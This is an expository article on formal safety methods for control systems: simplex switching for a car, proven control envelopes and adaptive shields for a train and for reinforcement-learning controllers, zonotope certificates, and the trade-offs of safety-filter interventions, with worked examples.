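Eberhart and colleagues developed a logic with two rules for this situation. If the stronger assumption holds throughout, the pull-over controller runs uninterrupted and the whole system has that controller's guarantee. If the assumption fails but the handover condition holds, the system has the braking controller's guarantee. Engineers can combine the two controllers' existing proofs instead of proving the whole system from scratch.

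The weaker guarantee still assumes that no other car hits the controlled car from behind and that all other cars stay between the minimum and maximum legal speeds, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where another car brakes to a standstill. The printed conditions also don't limit how hard the other cars may brake, although the safe distance depends on such a limit. This is probably an oversight, because a simpler one-lane example in the same paper includes the limit.

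When the danger has passed, control returns to the less restrictive controller. With a single threshold, control could flip back and forth many times a second, so Eberhart and colleagues use two. For example, the backup might take over when the gap falls to 2 metres above the safe distance and hand back control only when it reaches 5 metres above.

Endless switching could also keep the car from ever reaching the shoulder. The theorem for the complete system doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees the stopping point only for runs that end. Eberhart and colleagues also show how to force a run to end, for instance by counting the switches and leaving the backup in control after a set number.

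Eberhart and colleagues tested the system in simulation, with a research prototype from Mazda as the advanced controller. There were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping point in every setting where the other cars didn't brake. They describe two runs in which another car braked as the test car was accelerating to merge. After half a second of braking, the test car could resume its plan and merge in front of a car in the next lane. After two seconds of braking, merging in front was no longer provably safe, so the test car merged behind. They don't report the number of simulations or how often each controller took over, so their tests can't show how much the extra layers interfere with ordinary driving.

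### Control envelopes

A control envelope, unlike a formal safety envelope, specifies which actions are safe in each state. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that has to stop before a point e. The train may always brake, at a rate B. Like the car at the stop sign, it may accelerate only if it could still brake to a stop before e after accelerating until the next decision.

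Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² or accelerate at 0.5 m/s², and makes a decision every second. It needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes now, and 230.4 metres if it accelerates for a second first.

| Distance left | Accelerating | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 240 m | safe | safe |
| 220 m | unsafe | safe |
| 190 m | unsafe | too late |

A shield, or safety filter, is a program that enforces a control envelope. It passes on commands that the envelope permits and replaces any others with safe ones. A shield can replace a single command, whereas the simplex architecture switches between whole controllers.

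The proof for the train uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every cycle. Here the invariant is that the train can still stop before e. Feng and colleagues require proofs that:

- whenever the invariant is true, the train has not passed e
- every permitted action keeps the invariant true
- at least one permitted action exists whenever the invariant is true.

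By induction, the train then stays safe for as long as it runs and never reaches the situation in the last row of the table. The stall envelope has no proof like the last two, because its definition includes no actions.

### Shields that loosen as they learn

A train's brakes may be weaker than its designers expect. Feng and colleagues model the actual acceleration as θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. They prove safety once, with symbols for a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. The guaranteed braking rate is then

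(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the engineers initially know only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1. The guaranteed rate is 0.6 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s has to start braking 333 metres before e. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 m/s² and the distance falls to 235 metres. The tighter bounds let the shield permit more. Nobody has to redo the proof, because it holds for all values of the bounds. The proof also requires that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

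The measurements are noisy, so each bound has some chance of being wrong. In another version of the example, the unknown is the slope of the track, which changes the train's acceleration by an amount that varies with position. Suppose this amount changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre of track, and the sensor's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The train measures once a second at 20 m/s, and each bound may be wrong with a probability of one in a million. The shield then has to add these margins to the average measurement:

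| Latest measurements averaged | Margin for noise | Margin for distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 m/s² | 0 | 0.475 m/s² |
| 9 | 0.158 m/s² | 0.080 m/s² | 0.238 m/s² |
| 25 | 0.095 m/s² | 0.240 m/s² | 0.335 m/s² |

Averaging more measurements cancels more noise, but the older ones come from further back along the track. Feng and colleagues let a program learn how many to use. A poor choice makes the train slower but not less safe, provided the program chooses without access to the measured values. If it instead calculated ten independent bounds, each with a 1% chance of being too low, and kept the lowest, the chance of an error would be almost 10%. For a similar reason, the shield can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

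Every new bound that relies on noisy measurements uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers accept. The main theorem guarantees that the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least one minus this budget. When the budget runs out, the shield can't add any more of these bounds, but the guarantee still holds.

The theorem also assumes that the engineers know the noise distribution. If the noise in the example were twice as large as they thought, a bound from a single measurement would be wrong about 9 times in 1,000 instead of once in a million.

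### Tests of the adaptive shield

Feng and colleagues tested their shields in simulation on controllers that learn from rewards by trial and error. They compared controllers with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield. The table shows the average score after training and, for the controller without a shield, the average number of crashes during training.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
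|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing the same hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slope and little noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth slope and more noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either kind of shield. On the hill, the adaptive shield recovered about 54% of the score that the fixed shield lost. It recovered 79% and 89% on the varied tracks, and 95% in the aircraft task, where the controller could avoid drastic manoeuvres once it had inferred that the other aircraft was cooperating.

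An overly strict shield can keep the robot from learning its task. The robot has to cross a river by a bridge whose position it doesn't know, and it can see the bridge only from close by with its lamp on. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

The absence of crashes is limited evidence of safety. The simulations satisfied the shields' assumptions by design, so they tested the software, not whether a real train would behave like the model. In every task but the first, the permitted failure rate was one in ten million episodes. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 30 million episodes without a crash, but these experiments ran for thousands. The averages also come from only three training runs per method.

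Feng and colleagues report that the shields, written in unoptimised Python, took up between 2.5% and 14.3% of training time, or at most about 2.4 milliseconds per step. Of the 32 statements that needed proofs, 27 had automatic or nearly automatic proofs, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

### Computing a control envelope

One formula can define the train's envelope because the train's braking distance is easy to calculate. For more complicated machines, a program may have to compute the safe states. Hess and colleagues review several methods, including Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the controller and the disturbances as opponents in a game and computes every state from which the controller can avoid harm. Apart from numerical errors, this gives the largest possible safe set, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number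 of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, use a method that works better with many variables. They describe sets of states as zonotopes, which are intervals in one dimension and polygons with parallel opposite sides in two. They use a numerical tool to search for a zonotope from which some permitted input always brings the system back inside by the controller's next measurement of the state. Between measurements, the system may leave the zonotope as long as it stays within a wider safe region.

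The numerical tool is fast, but it rounds numbers and nobody has verified its code. Hellwig and colleagues therefore check the result in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The proof has to show that one zonotope lies inside another, which can be too hard for a general-purpose procedure but is easy to check when the right numbers are supplied.

In one dimension, the interval c ± g lies inside b ± h if

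g/h + |b − c|/h ≤ 1.

The interval from 2 to 4 has center c = 3 and half-width g = 1, and the interval from 0 to 5 has center b = 2.5 and half-width h = 2.5. The first lies inside the second because g/h + |c − b|/h = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than 1. With more dimensions, the two fractions become a matrix and a vector. The numerical tool finds them approximately, and KeYmaera X confirms that they are close enough.

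Neither of the two published examples, a sliding mass and a jet engine, has a complete proof. For the mass, Hellwig and colleagues checked by eye, on a plot, that one zonotope lies inside the other, though they note that their theorem could prove this formally. The equations of motion printed for the proof also seem to leave out disturbances, because they limit the error in the mass's speed to 10⁻⁷ m/s after a tenth of a second, while the largest disturbance in the example would change the speed by 0.01 m/s in that time.

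### The cost of intervening

A small safe set causes needless interventions, while a large one may rely on assumptions that fail. Suppose the car travelling at 20 m/s is now following another at the same speed. If a filter assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it requires a gap of 29.35 metres. If it allows for that car stopping instantly, it requires 54.35 metres. A driver who keeps a two-second gap, or 40 metres, always triggers the second filter but never the first. However, the first filter's guarantee no longer holds if the car ahead stops faster than assumed, for instance by hitting a stationary lorry.

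Hess and colleagues also warn of chattering, where the main controller keeps pushing the system to the edge of the safe set and the backup keeps pushing it back. One remedy is a control barrier function, which measures the remaining margin and limits how fast it may shrink. For example, a robot that can set its own speed might have to approach a wall at no more than half the remaining distance per second, which allows 10 m/s at 20 metres but only 1 m/s at 2 metres. The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the original, so corrections are smoother. However, such a function can be hard to find for a machine with complicated dynamics and limited brakes or motors, and the standard version assumes no disturbances.

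Interventions are justified if they reduce the risk enough. Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product of four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to cause a critical event, how likely that event is to be uncontrollable, and how likely an uncontrollable event is to cause severe harm. A safety filter reduces the third factor. Suppose every critical event would be uncontrollable without the filter, and the filter works exactly when its assumptions hold, which they do in 99% of these events. The filter then cuts the risk by a factor of 100, and a better proof from the same assumptions can't reduce it further.

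Neither Eberhart and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report how often their systems intervened. For the stall detector, we can estimate how often readings would leave the envelope from the coverage that Cruz-Camacho and colleagues calculated. If the wing spent equal time in every flight state, a reading would fall outside the one-sensor envelope about every 200 seconds at 6 m/s, every 16 seconds at 20 m/s, and every 4 seconds with the airspeed unknown. That is probably too often for a backup controller to take over each time.

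The system could wait for three uncertain readings in a row before switching to the backup. At 20 m/s, this would happen by chance less than once an hour if the readings were independent, but a wing that stays in an ambiguous flight state may produce many uncertain readings in a row. Waiting also delays the response, so the backup would have to recover from a deeper stall.

The survey's filters also assume exact knowledge of the system's state, whereas the stall monitor has only the energy of a signal. A reading can be outside the envelope because the wing is close to a stall or because a sensor has failed. Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but it could be fatal if the aircraft is flying normally near the ground.
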